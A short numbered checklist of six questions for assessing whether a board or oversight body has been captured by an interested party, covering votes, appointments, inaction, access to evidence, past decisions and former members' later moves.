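1. **Who would want to capture the body, and which decision do they want?** Count the votes they need to force it and to block it, with today's vacancies and the chair's powers included.
2. **Can one person reach every member?** Look at who appoints, dismisses, pays and informs them.
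3. **What happens if the body does nothing?** If the result suits the likely captor, delays deserve as much attention as votes.
4. **Can members get evidence that the company would prefer to withhold?** A right that nobody has used is weaker evidence than a record of requests and answers.
5. **When did the body last make a decision that cost the likely captor a lot?** If it never has, ask whether it would have acted differently without their pressure, which Bagley considers the crucial question and the hardest to answer.
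6. **Where did former members go, and why did they leave?** One move to a company proves little, but a pattern that matches their votes would justify an investigation.
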